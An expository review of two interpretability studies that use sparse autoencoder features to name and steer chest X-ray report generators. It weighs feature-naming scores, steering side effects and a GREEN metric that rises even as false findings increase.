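MAIRA-2 encodes an image with an encoder trained without text, and a 32-layer language model then writes the report. Bouzid and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR to train a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features on the output of a middle layer of the language model. The representations at that layer combine the image with all the text the model has processed, which can include an earlier report and the reason for the examination. During SAE training, that text also included the radiologist's own findings section.

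GPT-4o named the features from 50 examples each, then took a detection test on up to 200 others. It saw only text, because the researchers did not trust it to read chest X-rays. The results were sobering:

- 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75.
- About 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, roughly the level of guessing.

With so many test examples, luck is very unlikely to explain the scores above 0.75. Features with these scores included "aortic tortuosity or calcification" (0.89) and chest tube placement or removal (0.96), but also one that responded to the word "however" in descriptions of possible problems (0.93). A high score here means that a feature is associated with certain text. A feature named "pleural effusion" may activate because those words are already in the report, so its score is not evidence that the model detects fluid in the image.

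To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of the feature's direction $d_j$ to the layer's output $h$ at every word:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_j, \qquad \alpha = 10 \text{ or } -10$$

They generated reports for 7,906 examinations with and without this change. A language model then judged how much the intended content changed (on-target) and how much the rest of the report changed (off-target).

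Steering often failed. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed purely as intended, and about 35% of reports across all features did not change at all. Some of these cases should not count as failures, since there is no effusion to add when a report already describes effusions on both sides. Off-target changes were generally more common than on-target ones.

The effect of changing a feature varied greatly between features. Changing one for describing findings "without comparison to prior images" removed the comparisons from a report and left the findings intact. Changing one for notifying doctors by telephone added a pneumothorax and a second effusion to a patient's report, but no mention of a telephone call. This feature's name predicted its activation with an F1 score of 0.86, so even a name that predicts activation well may not describe the effect of changing the feature.

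The pleural effusion feature, with an F1 score of 0.84, had an intermediate result. Steering it caused both on-target and off-target changes in 27.4% of reports. In one example, the original report ruled out an effusion, but the steered report described a small one on the left and possible atelectasis. Bouzid and colleagues note that the two findings often occur together in the data.

The feature might represent both findings, or it might represent only the effusion, with the language model adding atelectasis because reports usually mention it next. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by inserting the sentence "There is a small left pleural effusion" into an unsteered report and letting the model continue. If atelectasis followed as often as it does with steering, the association would come from text patterns the language model learned. They could also steer with a random vector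 of the same length to measure how many off-target changes come from any disturbance of that size.

In either case, the steered model described an effusion even though the patient's image had not changed. This shows that the feature can produce the words, but not that fluid in a radiograph is what normally activates it.

### Steering to reduce errors in reports

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose features by their effect on errors, without naming them first. They trained SAEs on several layers of the language models in RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. For RadVLM, they kept about 500 features per steered layer whose activation differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They zeroed each feature in turn while the model wrote 100 validation reports, then counted the errors with a program called GREEN.

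The researchers put a feature on a "suppress" list if zeroing it reduced a type of error, and on a "boost" list if zeroing it caused more errors. During the final test, they set the suppress features to zero and doubled the boost features. They added only the resulting difference to the model's internal state, which kept the SAE's reconstruction errors out of the model.

The main measure is a weighted average of four scores: 40% GREEN, 30% RadGraph (agreement on findings and their relations), 20% CheXbert (agreement on 14 labels) and 10% BERTScore (similarity of wording). The table gives results on MIMIC-CXR.

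| Model | GREEN | Published gain in the weighted average | Gain recalculated from the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 to 28.8 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 to 31.4 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 22.3 to 24.9 | 17.0% | 9.7% |

All three models improved, but the published gain for CheXOne doesn't match the published scores. The paper gives CheXOne's starting average as 25.0, but applying the stated weights to the scores gives 26.6.

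For RadVLM, a higher score did not mean fewer errors. The steered model missed 654 fewer findings over 3,314 reports but reported 1,112 more false ones, about one extra for every three reports. The total number of significant errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014. GREEN can still increase because it divides the number of correctly reported findings $M$ by that number plus the errors $E$:

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M+E}$$

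A report with three correct findings and six errors scores 0.33. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, the report has four correct findings and seven errors, and its score rises to 0.36.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards more complete reporting. They argue that many of the added findings are repetitive or templated text and that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a redundant remark. That may be true on average, but in one of their own examples the steered model made a more serious error, reporting a pleural effusion and atelectasis for a normal examination in the IU X-ray collection. Across that collection, steering reduced total errors by 713 but increased false findings by 223.

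In the paper's title, "universal" and "specific" refer to whether features have similar effects across models, not to how many findings they cover. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the average effects of up to 100 features per layer on four types of error: false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. The boost features had very similar effects in all three models, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.95. The effects of the suppress features were less alike, with a similarity of only 0.25 between LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. The researchers conclude that the models report well in similar ways but make mistakes in different ways.

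Two models could have the same error profile without sharing any clinical concept. Part of the similarity may also come from damage that almost any ablation causes. In one layer of RadVLM, zeroing a feature increased false findings for 494 of the 500 tested. If most ablations do this in every model, the boost features will have similar error profiles whatever they represent. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen features would show how much similarity to expect.

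Feature 2541 in RadVLM is the paper's clearest link to particular findings. It activates most strongly on phrases such as "left pleural effusion with associated left basilar atelectasis". "Effusion with atelectasis" would be a natural name for it, but the researchers do not give their features clinical names. Zeroing the feature reduced missed findings by 0.09 per report and increased false findings by 0.14. The researchers warn against assuming that zeroing it simply deletes phrases about effusions.

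Researchers could test whether such a feature carries evidence from the image by asking the model whether an effusion is present and recording the probability it gives to "yes". They would do this before and after zeroing the feature, using pairs of similar patients in which only one has an effusion. If the feature carries evidence of fluid, zeroing it should make the model give the higher probability to the patient with the effusion less often. If the feature only makes the model more likely to write about effusions, or tracks the kind of patient who has them, the probability should fall for both patients and their order should mostly stay the same.
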